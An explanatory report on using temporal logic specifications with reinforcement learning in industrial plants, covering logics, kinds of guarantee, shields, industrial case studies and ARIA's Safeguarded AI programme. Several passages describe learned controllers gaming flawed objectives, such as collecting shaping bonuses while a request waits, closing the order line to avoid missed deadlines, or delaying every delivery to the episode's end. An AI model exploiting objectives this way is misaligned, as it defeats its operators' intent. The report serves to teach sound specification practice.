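# Temporal logic specifications for reinforcement learning in industrial systems: what can be guaranteed and what prevents use at scale

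## What reinforcement learning, temporal logic and a task guarantee are

Reinforcement learning produces a controller by trial and error. A program tries actions on a system, or on a simulation of it, receives a number that scores each result, and adjusts its behaviour to raise the score. Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for stating how a system must behave over time, for example that a tank never overflows or that every request eventually gets an answer. To combine the two, engineers write the task as a temporal logic formula and train the controller to satisfy it. The trained controller often comes with what its makers call a guarantee, a word researchers use for at least four different claims.

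The example used from here on is a storage tank whose level is a whole number from 0 (empty) to 10 (full). The pump that fills it is either on or off. Customers downstream draw water in amounts that vary from one time step to the next. Occasionally a customer requests a delivery, which may have to wait until the tank holds enough water. Only one request waits at a time. The level must stay between 1 and 9, and the tank must eventually serve every request.

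*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes a similar example, a 100-litre hot-water tank that loses up to 1 litre per second and gains between 1 and 2 litres per second while its inlet valve is open. The tank must neither overflow nor run dry. A heater keeps the water warm, and its energy use depends on the filling level in a way that nobody knows beforehand. Engineers can write down the limits on the level, but the controller has to learn how to run the tank within them using the least energy.

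### The plant as a decision process, and the trouble with rewards

Nearly all the theory describes the plant as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action. For the tank, a state is the level and whether a request is waiting, and the actions are "pump on" and "pump off". If the level is 5 and the pump is on, the next level might be 6 with probability 0.7 and 5 with probability 0.3, depending on how much the customers draw. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so the state must include anything from the past that still matters.

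A policy is the rule that chooses an action in each situation, and today it is usually a trained neural network. *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) sets out the standard problem, in which the learning program is given the states and actions but not the probabilities that an action leads from one state to another. The program has to estimate these probabilities, directly or indirectly, by trying actions in a simulator or on the real system and observing the results.

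The reward is the number that the program receives after each step. What it tries to maximise is the expected value of the return

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards in order of time and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. A factor below 1 keeps the infinite sum finite. It also makes late rewards worth less than early ones: at γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent of the same reward now, and at γ = 0.9 it counts for almost nothing.

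Suppose an engineer gives the tank's controller +1 for each delivery and −10 whenever the level leaves the permitted band. Without discounting, a policy that overflows the tank once to make eleven extra deliveries scores higher than one that does neither, though the engineer never intended that trade. Suppose training is also slow, so the engineer adds +0.1 for every step on which the level is near 5. The bonus is meant only to help the controller learn, but it is added to the same sum as the real objectives, so a policy can collect it by holding the level steady while a request waits.

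Jothimurugan and colleagues argue that reward engineering conflates task specification (what the controller should accomplish) with reward shaping (which rewards will help it learn). In their example, a warehouse robot must carry boxes without colliding with anything. Its designers have to decide when in the task to give rewards, how large to make the collision penalty relative to the reward for a correct move, and how finely to reward partial progress. Each choice changes the robot's behaviour. The problem is more serious when safety is at stake. Hasanbeig, Kroening and Abate (2019), in *Towards Verifiable and Safe Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, observed that most work on safe reinforcement learning had expressed safety through the reward, and that a discounted reward may need careful tuning before it gives the intended result.

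Some tasks also cannot be expressed with an ordinary reward, which depends only on the current state and action. If a robot must go to a place and then come back, the right reward at a point on the route depends on which leg of the trip the robot is on, and a reward without memory cannot depend on that.

### Statements about time

Linear temporal logic (LTL) builds formulas from basic statements that are true or false at each step, such as "level ≤ 9" or "request". A labelling function connects these formulas to the MDP by specifying which statements are true in each state of the plant. LTL joins the statements with "and", "or", "not" and "implies" (→), and adds four operators for time.

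| Formula | It holds when | Example from the tank |
|---|---|---|
| G p (always) | p is true now and at every later step | G(level ≤ 9): the level never exceeds 9 |
| F p (eventually) | p is true now or at some later step | F delivered: a delivery takes place sooner or later |
| X p (next) | p is true at the next step | X pump_on: the pump is on one step from now |
| p U q (until) | q becomes true at some point, and p is true at every step before that | pump_on U (level ≥ 5): the pump runs until the level reaches 5 |

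The operators can be nested, and their order changes the meaning. GF p means that p is true infinitely often, while FG p means that p eventually becomes true and stays true. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) expresses standard control tasks in short formulas, such as G up for balancing a pole on a cart and FG up for swinging a pendulum upright and holding it there.

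The two requirements on the tank become

G(1 ≤ level ≤ 9)

G(request → F delivered)

The second formula reads: at every step, if there is a request, then a delivery happens at that step or later.

Both formulas have precedents in *The Temporal Logic of Programs* (Pnueli, 1977), which proposed temporal logic as a tool for proving programs correct. Earlier methods mostly dealt with programs that read an input, compute an output and stop. Pnueli also wanted to cover operating systems and other programs that run indefinitely and respond to events. One of his examples was a buffer whose load must stay between 0 and its capacity N, which has the same form as the tank's level requirement. Another was a system that must respond to every request, which he wrote in exactly the form of the delivery formula. He used only G and F; X and U became part of the standard language later. He also noted that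 the underlying model applies generally to engineering systems that evolve in discrete steps.

In the same year, Lamport's *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (1977) introduced the terms "safety" and "liveness" for two classes of property. A safety requirement is that something bad never happens, and a finite record can show its violation. If the tank's log contains a single reading of 10, the level formula has failed, and no later reading can change that. Safety requirements can also involve timing. To limit wear, Alshiekh and colleagues added a rule to their hot-water tank that the valve, once opened or closed, must keep its setting for at least three seconds. This is a safety requirement because a log of a few seconds is enough to show a breach.

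Liveness requires that something good eventually happens, or keeps happening, and no finite record can show a violation. The delivery formula is a liveness requirement. A three-week wait does not violate it, because the delivery could still come tomorrow.

Few plant managers would accept an "eventually" with no time limit, but Pnueli deliberately left aside whether a response takes microseconds or seconds. Adding a deadline turns the requirement into a safety requirement. For example, "every request gets its delivery within 30 steps" is a safety requirement because 30 steps without a delivery are enough to prove the failure. Signal temporal logic (STL), a later language for measured quantities, has such time limits built in.

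Either half of the tank's specification is easy to satisfy if the other is ignored. A tank that starts at level 5 and never releases water always meets the level formula but fails the first request, while emptying the tank to fill a large order meets the request but violates the level formula.

### Satisfaction probability

A single run of the plant either satisfies a formula or does not. Because demand is random, the same policy produces different runs on different days, so researchers score a policy by its satisfaction probability, which is the probability that a run under that policy satisfies the formula. They maximise this probability instead of the expected return.

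The two measures can rank policies differently. Jothimurugan and colleagues give an example with two actions. The first leads straight to the goal with probability 0.5 and otherwise to a dead end. The second leads to a waiting state, from which the system reaches the goal with a small probability ε at each step. For the formula "F goal", the first action has a satisfaction probability of 0.5 and the second has a satisfaction probability of 1, however small ε is, because F sets no time limit. Under a discounted reward for being at the goal, the first action has the higher value once ε is small enough.

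Small risks accumulate under an "always" requirement. If a policy lets the tank level leave its band with probability 0.001 at each step, independently of earlier steps, the probability of completing 1,000 steps without a violation is about 0.37. At one step per minute, that is less than 17 hours of operation. Over an unlimited run, the probability of satisfying the level formula is zero, even though the controller behaves correctly 99.9 per cent of the time. A satisfaction probability is therefore hard to interpret without the length of the run.

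Researchers began applying temporal logic to reinforcement learning in the 2010s. *Probably Approximately Correct MDP Learning and Control With Temporal Logic Constraints* (Fu and Topcu, 2014) and *A Learning Based Approach to Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes* (Sadigh, Kim and colleagues, 2014) are among the earliest papers. Both turn the formula into an automaton, a finite machine that tracks progress on the task, and combine it with the MDP. The combined model, called a product, supplies the memory that a plain reward lacks. Sadigh and colleagues tested their method on a robot in a grid and on a network of traffic intersections.

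### Four claims that share one name

A convergence guarantee states that a learning algorithm will arrive at an optimal policy given unlimited training. It assumes that the plant behaves as one fixed MDP and that training keeps trying every action in every state, and it does not establish how good the policy will be when training stops. *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, 2019) presents an algorithm that converges to a policy maximising the satisfaction probability, without estimating the MDP's transition probabilities. The earlier theorem by Sadigh and colleagues is narrower. If some policy satisfies the formula with probability one, any algorithm that maximises their reward will find such a policy, provided that the discount factor is close enough to 1 and the penalty for bad states is large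 enough. The theorem establishes that suitable values exist, but an engineer still has to find them. For tasks that no policy can satisfy with certainty, which must include many in real plants, Sadigh and colleagues offered only evidence from their case studies.

A PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee fills that gap. It applies to the policy learned from a number of samples fixed in advance, and it assumes that those samples come from the same MDP in which the policy will later run. It means that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learned policy's satisfaction probability is within ε of the best achievable. If the best policy for the tank reaches 0.98, then with ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, at least 99 training runs in 100, on average, yield a policy that reaches 0.93 or more. Fu and Topcu obtained such a guarantee over a finite time horizon, with a number of samples that grows polynomially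 with the size of the MDP, the size of the automaton, the horizon, 1/ε and 1/δ. The finite horizon is essential because Yang and colleagues proved that, without further assumptions about the plant, no algorithm can give a PAC guarantee for a formula that needs an unlimited run to decide. Both of the tank's formulas are of this kind.

Convergence and PAC guarantees are both limited because they only compare the learned policy with the best one available. Suppose the pump is too small for the demand, so that even the best policy keeps the level within its band on only 60 per cent of days. An algorithm can then meet its guarantee and still produce a controller that fails on about four days in ten.

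A shield is a component that blocks or replaces dangerous actions before they reach the plant. While the system runs, the shield guarantees that no action leading to a violation gets through, whatever the policy proposes, provided that the shield's model includes everything the plant can do. The model can be coarse. For the hot-water tank, Alshiekh and colleagues needed the ranges of inflow and outflow but no probabilities. If the real outflow exceeds the assumed maximum, the guarantee no longer holds. Their shield enforces only safety requirements, so it prevents the tank from overflowing but does not ensure that every request is served.

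Unlike the other three, shields can protect the plant during training. Convergence and PAC results concern the policy at the end of learning and allow any number of overflows before then. Hasanbeig and colleagues pointed out that many exploration methods allow visits to unsafe states, and that most physical systems could break before the program learned anything useful this way.

The remaining claim concerns one finished policy and comes from a proof or a test. A proof that the policy meets the specification assumes that the model used in the proof matches the plant, and a test assumes that the trials resemble real operation. An engineer can check a network in the same way whether it was trained on a badly designed reward or on a formula, and Jothimurugan and colleagues accordingly treat verification as a separate line of research from learning with specifications. One method they list computes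 all the states that the system can reach under the policy and checks whether any are unsafe. The result applies only to that policy, so it no longer applies once somebody retrains the network, even if the formula, the plant and the training algorithm stay the same.

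## Deciding whether a formal specification is worth its cost in a plant

A plant that wants any of these guarantees has to pay for a formula, for a model that connects the formula to the equipment, and for people who can maintain both. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, give the usual argument for paying: specifications describe complicated behaviour over time more concisely than rewards do, and they make it possible to prove things about a trained network. Their subject is robots. For a plant, the argument amounts to four claims, any of which could be false while the others are true:

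- Engineers can state requirements without designing a reward.
- Operators, suppliers and regulators can read a formula and object to it.
- When the task changes, engineers edit the formula instead of designing a new reward.
- Engineers can attach test results and proofs to a requirement that they wrote down beforehand.

Several companies have used reinforcement learning to run real equipment without temporal logic, and their experience gives some idea of what they lost.

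### Plants that went ahead without temporal logic

The longest-running example is a distillation column at Yokkaichi in Japan, where ENEOS Materials (part of JSR until April 2022) purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Two valves control the liquid level in the column and how far waste heat can replace steam. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, plant staff say they had tried and failed to automate the valves with conventional control systems. Operators therefore adjusted them by hand, about every 15 minutes according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a 2026 article sponsored by Yokogawa.

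Yokogawa, a Japanese supplier of automation equipment, began the project with JSR in August 2020. Its engineers built a simulator of the plant and trained a policy on it using an algorithm Yokogawa had developed with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. They compared the policy's choices with past operating data. Then, for six months, operators reviewed its recommendations and typed in the ones they accepted. After that, the policy set the valves directly for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. According to Yokogawa (2022), all the product met its standard and the operators had little to do beyond monitoring.

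ENEOS Materials formally adopted the controller in March 2023, after almost a year of further operation. Yokogawa (2023) reported that it used 40 per cent less steam than operators had when they controlled the level by hand. In 2026 Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, told a Yokogawa user conference that the controller had run for more than four years without a problem caused by the model. The supplier and its customer are the only sources for these results.

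The plant never relied on the policy for safety. Fixed rules limited what the policy could do with the valves. The existing alarms, emergency shutdown and interlocks (mechanisms that block an action unless certain conditions hold) stayed in place, and operators could stop the policy and return to ordinary control.

DeepMind and Google took a similar path with cooling. From 2016, a program recommended settings to the operators of Google's data centres, who carried them out by hand. *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (MIT Technology Review, 2018) put the energy saving in that phase at around 40 per cent. In August 2018, *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) announced that the program now controlled the cooling directly. Every five minutes it read thousands of sensors, predicted how much energy different combinations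 of actions would use, and chose the lowest-energy combination that met its constraints. The improvement over the historical baseline grew from 12 per cent at launch to about 30 per cent nine months later.

The program discarded any action if its predictions about that action were uncertain. It checked the remaining actions against the operators' list of limits, and the local control system then checked them against its own. Operators could take over at any time, and a violated constraint triggered an automatic fallback. The engineers also confined the program to a narrow operating range, accepting smaller savings.

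It is unclear whether this program used reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it because no public primary source rules out ordinary predictive control. But Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, who adapted the program for other buildings, describe its algorithm as reinforcement learning in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022).

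They ran their own trials, which the survey does count, with Trane Technologies, a supplier of building management systems. The controller ran the chillers of a university campus and of a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. For three months at each site, it alternated day by day with Trane's rule-based controller and used about 9 per cent less energy at one site and 13 per cent less at the other. It had to respect 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on later sensor readings. It could check the action constraints exactly but could only predict whether the readings would stay within bounds. The building management system ran its own safety checks and could alter an action before it reached the equipment. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) describes another cooling controller, which TELUS and the Vector Institute developed for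 telecommunications sites in Canada.

*The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, May 2026) gives a less encouraging result from a trial on the heating network of a research factory in Darmstadt. Every three minutes, a policy chose settings for two combined heat and power units, a boiler and a heat store. If the temperature in the network's buffer tank left its permitted range, the old rule-based controller took over until the temperature returned to that range. The engineers compared the two controllers over 90 simulated days and over 3 days on the real network.

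| Measure | Simulation: rules | Simulation: learned | Real network: rules | Real network: learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (cents per kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Shortfall below target temperature (K) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency (%) | 69.7 | 72.1 | 74.7 | 72.4 |
| Running time of heat and power units (hours, longer is better) | 15.6 | 4.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 |
| CO₂ emissions (g per kWh) | 266.2 | 242.3 | 279.6 | 275.8 |

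On the real network, the learned policy did worse than the old rules on every measure except emissions. The trial lasted only three days and the two controllers started from different conditions, but the learned policy's temperature shortfall was three times as large, which is hard to explain by those limitations alone.

None of these accounts mentions a temporal logic formula.

### The four claims against this record

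In the Trane buildings, the reward was simply the negative of the energy used in the last five minutes, and most of the work went into the constraints. Luo and colleagues found that facility managers could tell whether a given situation broke a rule but could not list all the rules in advance, because they had never needed to. Some combinations of rules left the controller with no permitted action. Others forbade things that the old controller did routinely, and the engineers had to go back to Trane to relax them. Using temporal logic would not have avoided these problems, since the formula has to contain the same rules. At best, software could have found some of the contradictions before the trial began.

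People find limits easier to state than penalties. Luo and colleagues found it very hard to get penalty values for broken constraints, so they filtered out the actions that would break them instead. The Darmstadt engineers used penalties, so they had to decide how much money a degree of missing heat or an extra generator start was worth. They used the old controller as their reference for the weights. The resulting policy failed to exploit the hours of favourable electricity prices, and Lademann and colleagues attribute this partly to the weighting. With a temporal logic formula, the temperature limits and the minimum running time would no longer need weights. The plant would still need a reward for the energy bill, because no fixed threshold defines an acceptable bill.

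Whether anybody would review a formula is harder to tell. At Yokkaichi people reviewed valve movements. During the 35-day run operators phoned a manager to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was doing things with the valves that they had not thought of. The staff describe the controller as holding the level within 5 per cent of its target, which would make a short formula:

G(|level − target| ≤ 5%)

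An operator who had read and approved the formula would have been just as nervous, because it does not specify how the policy will move the valves. Lademann and colleagues likewise warn that a policy can perform well and still lose operators' acceptance because it behaves differently from the controller they know.

In the Trane buildings, the supplier and the facility managers reviewed the written constraints and corrected them over many rounds. But a precise constraint can be hard to read. One temperature limit there consisted of three nested minimums and maximums over six other quantities, some of which changed over time. None of these accounts describes a regulator reading a specification, so that part of the claim is untested.

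The claim about changing tasks has hardly been tested, because the equipment changed much more than the tasks did. In the Trane buildings, sensors drifted and chillers lost efficiency between cleanings, so the engineers retrained their model every day. Yokogawa announced in 2023 that the same policy stayed in use at Yokkaichi after modifications during a maintenance shutdown, but its later case study describes a new version that started in April 2022 after a shutdown. These may have been different shutdowns, but the evidence that the policy survives changes to the plant is weaker than the announcement suggests. In Darmstadt, new components or a new electricity tariff could mean reworking the simulator, retraining and repeating the search for good training settings, and a formula would save none of this labour.

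It would save some where the requirements themselves vary. The Darmstadt network has one mode for production and another for heating the building, with different limits on the buffer temperature T:

G(production → 45 ≤ T ≤ 85)

G(building → 40 ≤ T ≤ 85)

To add a third mode, the engineers would have to write one more line and train the policy for that mode, but they would not have to rebalance a sum of penalties. The best practical support for the claim comes from Luo and colleagues, who had no stake in temporal logic. They concluded that large-scale use depends on having to define less of the problem at each new site, and they wanted an easier way to translate customers' tasks into a form the controller could use.

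The evidence supports writing requirements down, though not necessarily in temporal logic. Because the Trane constraints were explicit, the engineers could report how often each controller satisfied each one. Both controllers broke some, usually where the limit was too tight. The engineers also tolerated a small amount of violation, which a plain "always" formula does not allow. A plant like this needs a requirement that accounts for the size or frequency of violations, such as an STL formula or a bound on probability.

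Without a stated requirement, the Yokkaichi claim of "no problems in four years" depends on what the plant counts as a problem. Even with a clear definition, the 35-day run would be limited evidence of reliability, because 840 hours without a failure are compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with an average of one failure every 280 hours, assuming failures occur independently at a constant rate.

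### ARIA's bet on guaranteed control

The main public attempt to settle the question was Safeguarded AI, a £59m programme launched in 2024 by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder. In May 2026 the programme's new director, Ammann, restated its original aims in *Safeguarded AI*. They were to show that advanced AI could bring economic benefits in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should reach users only through a "gatekeeper". A gatekeeper combines a formal model of the plant, a safety specification, and software that produces both a policy and checkable evidence that the policy meets the specification.

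ARIA opened the industrial part of its Safeguarded AI programme on 7 August 2024. The call for proposals (*Safeguarded AI*, 2024) offered £5.4m to about ten teams and planned a second phase of £8.4m (£8.2m elsewhere in the same document) for two to four of those teams or for newcomers. ARIA wanted to challenge the view that AI with guarantees adds no economic value beyond ordinary AI, and hoped that an operator would be using such a system in real operations by 2028. It looked for domains where unreliability was already holding automation back, the science was well understood, and an existing controller could serve as a baseline. Its candidates included chemical processes and water systems.

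The first phase was for groundwork: interviews with users, hand-written models and specifications, data, and test problems of increasing difficulty. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page singles out one team, SAILS, which works on pharmaceutical supply chains. The team interviewed more than 80 professionals, built a library of mathematical models and identified promising applications. It is now working with industrial partners to build and test those applications. This work roughly matches the aims of the first phase, but it does not show whether the guarantees are worth their cost.

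The second phase was meant to answer that, but ARIA cancelled it. ARIA had first planned to give one organisation an £18m grant for the machine-learning side of the programme (ARIA, 2025). In November 2025 David Dalrymple, then the director, explained in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he had stopped the selection because general AI models were improving so fast that many of the capabilities would soon arrive anyway. ARIA put the £18m into tools for modelling and proof instead. It then announced that it would not proceed with the second call for cyber-physical applications, in which software controls physical equipment. Existing projects would run to their scheduled end, and a few might get extensions.

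ARIA's reasons had little to do with industry. It had expected that dangerous AI might not become openly available. Progress proved that wrong, so protecting software from attack looked more urgent. Ammann adds that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The experiment that might have shown whether plants wanted guarantees, and whether the guarantees were worth their cost, did not take place.

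The May 2026 thesis makes cybersecurity the initial focus. Industrial process control and water operations remain possible applications, but the programme is due to finish at the end of 2027, and Ammann leaves open whether a further call that year would make sense. The open call on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page is for security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. Some of the theory ARIA supports could still be useful in plants later. For example, its list of funded teams includes a University of Birmingham project on certificates for temporal logic, the kind of proof that covers systems with random behaviour.

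### Which plants should pay

Most plants already have a cheaper option in proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control or model predictive control (MPC). A PID controller adjusts a valve according to the present error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. MPC uses a model to compute the best sequence of actions over the next minutes or hours, carries out the first one, then recomputes from new measurements. Limits on levels, temperatures and flows can be included directly in that computation. According to Yokogawa, PID copes badly with several disturbances at once, and controllers that rely on a predictive model struggle with sudden vaporisation or large changes in raw material. Yokogawa has a commercial interest in this claim, but the failed attempts at Yokkaichi support it for that column. The evidence that existing controllers are inadequate is weaker elsewhere, because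 none of the savings reported above was measured against MPC. The baselines were manual operation, past performance and fixed rules.

Luo and colleagues chose reinforcement learning over MPC partly because it didn't require a detailed physical model of each building. Much of that advantage disappears if plant operators want a formal guarantee, because shields and proofs also need a model. Even a carefully built simulator may not be accurate enough. The Darmstadt engineers calibrated theirs to within 6 per cent of measured electricity and 5 per cent of measured gas over two days, but it still missed most of the temperature shortfall, so a proof based on it would have had the same error.

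Temporal logic with reinforcement learning suits a fairly narrow range of plants, those whose engineers know the limits of what the process can do, which is enough for a shield, but cannot predict the process well enough to optimise it. If the engineers have an accurate model and simple constraints, model predictive control will usually do. If they have no model, a formula gives them a clear target for training and testing but no assurance in advance.

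| The plant | What suits it |
|---|---|
| A PID loop or a set of rules already does the job | Keep it, as ENEOS Materials did everywhere else on its site where such control worked |
| The requirements are limits on measured quantities, and an accurate model exists | MPC |
| No accurate model, one stable task, and interlocks that already catch the dangerous states | Reinforcement learning with a plain reward, fixed limits and an operator override |
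| Costly violations that interlocks do not catch, or tasks that often change or depend on order and deadlines, and a model that at least bounds the plant's behaviour | Reinforcement learning with a temporal logic specification |
| The same needs, but no usable model | Operators stay in charge, and engineers use the formula to check the logs |

Rough arithmetic helps with borderline cases. Suppose an overflow of the storage tank costs £200,000, and a float switch that cuts the pump already keeps overflows to one in 20 years. A perfect shield would then save an average of £10,000 a year, which is probably less than the cost of an engineer to keep its model up to date.

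Now suppose the tank serves several customers, each late delivery costs £20,000, ten deliveries are late every year, and the rules for which customer comes first change each quarter. A float switch cannot detect a late delivery. Preventing half of the late deliveries would save £100,000 a year, and the engineers would also avoid redesigning the reward four times a year. They would first have to give every delivery a deadline that a shield could enforce.

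## Writing the specification

A shift supervisor might state the tank's requirements in one sentence: keep the level between 1 and 9, and deliver within half an hour of every request. An engineer turns that sentence into a formula in four steps, each of which requires decisions that the supervisor did not have to make. The engineer names the basic statements, chooses the operators, sets the time limits, and tests the result on runs that people at the plant have already judged.

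### From a sentence to a formula

The basic statements are the yes-or-no facts that the formula combines. The tank example needs statements for the limits on the level and for two events, "request" and "delivered". From here on, "request" is true only on the step when a request arrives, although it could also be defined as true on every step while a customer waits. "Delivered" is true only on the step when a delivery is completed.

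Whoever writes the specification also decides how much margin the limits leave. The tank is full at 10, so a limit of 9 leaves one unit to spare. Microsoft's *Moab Tutorial 1*, a lesson on training a robot to balance a ball on a plate, also builds in a margin by counting the ball as fallen once it is further from the centre than 80 per cent of the plate's radius.

With the deadline added, the level limits still use G, and the delivery rule still uses "implies" and F inside a G. Without the outer G, the delivery rule would cover only a request that arrives on the first step.

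If the controller acts once a minute, half an hour is 30 steps. F[0,30] delivered means that a delivery happens now or on one of the next 30 steps. With ∧ for "and", the specification becomes

G(1 ≤ level ≤ 9) ∧ G(request → F[0,30] delivered)

The engineer then writes a few short runs, asks the supervisor which ones are acceptable, and compares the answers with the formula. In the runs below, the level stays between 3 and 7 unless the table gives another value.

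| Run | Supervisor | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Request at step 10, delivery at step 25 | Accept | True |
| Request at step 10, delivery at step 41 | Reject | False |
| Request at step 10, delivery at step 25, level 10 at step 12 | Reject | False |
| No request all day | Accept | True |
| Request at step 10, just as the delivery for an earlier request finishes, and no delivery after that | Reject | True |

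The last run exposes a mistake. A delivery that completes an old order on the same step as a new request counts for both, so the new customer gets nothing and the formula is still true. The remedy is to start looking one step later:

G(request → X F[0,29] delivered)

This still allows 30 steps, but a delivery in the same step as the request no longer counts. The engineer probably would not have found the error by rereading the formula, because "request → F delivered" looks like what the supervisor asked for.

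### LTL, LTL on finite runs, or STL

LTL describes infinite runs. This suits a plant meant to operate indefinitely, and most convergence results for reinforcement learning concern LTL formulas. But logs and training episodes are finite, so *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) uses LTL on finite runs, usually written LTLf. LTLf keeps the same operators but changes what they mean at the end of a run.

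Under LTLf, F p is false if the log ends before p happens, and X p is false on the last step because there is no next step. A request that arrives five minutes before the log ends, and is still undelivered at the end, therefore breaks the delivery rule, although the controller had 25 minutes left. Engineers have to let the log run past the last deadline or leave such requests out of the count.

GF p and FG p have different meanings in LTL, but on a finite run both are true exactly when p holds on the last step. An engineer who writes GF(level = 5) to say that the tank should keep returning to its middle level has only required the level to be 5 on the last step.

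Time limits in STL are expressed in real time. If the engineers later make the controller act every ten seconds, a 30-minute deadline stays the same in STL, but a formula that counts steps has to be changed to 180 steps. STL also measures how far a run is from the boundary between satisfying and violating the formula, in addition to whether it satisfies it.

*Reinforcement Learning Agent Training with Goals for Real World Tasks* (Zhao and Campos, 2021) raises two objections to STL. The first is that the designer has to set a time limit for every task, which is awkward when training episodes vary in length. This objection matters little in a plant, where the deadline is part of what the customer wants. The second is that the margin is available only when the whole run is over, which makes it a poor signal to learn from. This objection is a real difficulty for training, but not for checking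 a finished log.

| | LTL | LTLf | STL |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it describes | An endless run | A finite record | Measurements over time |
| "Within 30 minutes", at one step per minute | 31 alternatives joined by "or" | 31 alternatives joined by "or" | F[0,30] |
| Result | True or false | True or false | True or false, with a margin |
| Where it fits best | Guarantees for unlimited operation | Training episodes, batches, logs | Limits on measured quantities, deadlines |
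| Main weakness | No log can settle G(request → F delivered) | The verdict depends on where the record stops | Margins mix different units |

For the tank, STL is the natural choice. A plant whose tools accept only LTL can get the same effect with a timer. Engineers add a basic statement "late", which is true whenever a request has waited more than 30 minutes, and the delivery rule becomes G(not late). They must then check the labelling function, which now encodes the deadline, as carefully as they would have checked the longer formula.

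### Robustness in STL

The margin in STL is called robustness. For a statement x < c it is c − x, and for x > c it is x − c, so a positive number means the statement is true with that much to spare. "Not" reverses the sign. "And" takes the minimum of its parts, and "or" the maximum. G takes the smallest value over the period it covers, and F the largest. Zhao and Campos explain that if a run has robustness r, no disturbance smaller than r can make it violate the formula.

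Suppose the tank's level goes 5, 7, 8, 6. The distances from the upper limit of 9 are 4, 2, 1 and 3, so G(level ≤ 9) has a robustness of 1, the smallest distance. If the third reading had been 10, the robustness would have been −1.

Deliveries fit this scheme less well, because a yes-or-no event has no natural margin. The engineer can replace "delivered" with "at least 4 units drawn", and F[0,30] then takes the largest draw within the window. But robustness defined this way measures how far a quantity is from its limit, not how late an event is, so a delivery one minute after the window closes gets the same score as one a day after.

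Units cause a more serious problem. Take a vessel whose pressure must stay below a limit and whose temperature must stay above a target. The pressure is 0.5 bar under its limit and the temperature is 5 degrees over its target. The robustness is

min(0.5, 5) = 0.5

The robustness of 0.5 comes entirely from the pressure. It would be the same if the temperature were 50 degrees over its target or only 1 degree over. If the engineer records pressure in kilopascals, the pressure margin becomes 50 and the robustness becomes 5, which now comes entirely from the temperature, even though nothing in the vessel has changed.

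Zhao and Campos divide each margin by the range of its variable, which they estimate from sampled values, and they found this essential for good results on real problems. If the pressure normally varies over 2 bar and the temperature over 100 degrees, a pressure margin of 0.5 bar becomes 0.25 and a temperature margin of 5 degrees becomes 0.05. The robustness is the smaller value, 0.05, so the temperature is the tighter of the two even though its original margin was the larger number. Errors in the estimated range distort the margins. For example, a single faulty reading that doubles the temperature range halves the temperature margin. Dividing by the distance between normal operation and the alarm limit avoids this, if the plant has reliable alarm limits.

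Scaling never changes the sign of the robustness, so the choice of units doesn't affect whether a run passes. But the minimum can still hide margins, and after scaling it hides the one for pressure. Zhao and Campos acknowledge this masking effect and point to newer definitions that replace the minimum and maximum, but they left those for later work. Someone checking a log can avoid the problem by reporting each margin separately, but it is harder to avoid when robustness also serves as the training reward.

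Adalat and Belardinelli avoid mixing units by giving every basic statement a value between 0 and 1, again using the minimum for "and". This replaces the judgement about units with one about labels, because the engineer has to decide which temperature counts as 0.5.

### Errors that a correct-looking formula can contain

Any run without a request satisfies the delivery rule, because a rule of the form "if this, then that" is true when "this" never occurs. If the simulator generates no requests, a policy that ignores customers gets a perfect score, and the fault goes unnoticed until the first real order. If one of the controller's actions closes the line through which orders arrive, training may well produce a policy that closes it to avoid missing deadlines. Counting how often requests occur in the test runs shows whether the rule has been tested. A formula that held in 1,000 runs has barely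 been tested if only three of them contained a request.

Requirements can also conflict. Suppose a customer orders 9 units, to be drawn in a single step. The level never exceeds 9, so the delivery would empty the tank, and no run can both fill the order and keep water in the tank, as the specification requires. Software can find such a contradiction from the formula and a few facts about the tank. Other conflicts depend on timing. A rule that the pump must rest for 40 minutes after it stops causes a conflict only when a request arrives early in the rest period and the tank holds too little water to serve it.

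During training, a conflict between two requirements looks like slow learning because the satisfaction probability levels off below 1 and stays there despite further training. If training finds policies that satisfy each requirement alone but none that satisfies both, the requirements probably conflict, and someone with authority over the plant has to decide which one to relax.

Engineers will find it harder to notice that a rule lacks a deadline, because they can't detect the omission from any log. Suppose they train a policy on 100-step episodes with the original rule, G(request → F delivered), interpreted in LTLf. If the policy receives the time step as an input, it may delay every delivery until step 100 and still satisfy the formula in each episode. The real tank's operation has no final step, so the same policy may never deliver.

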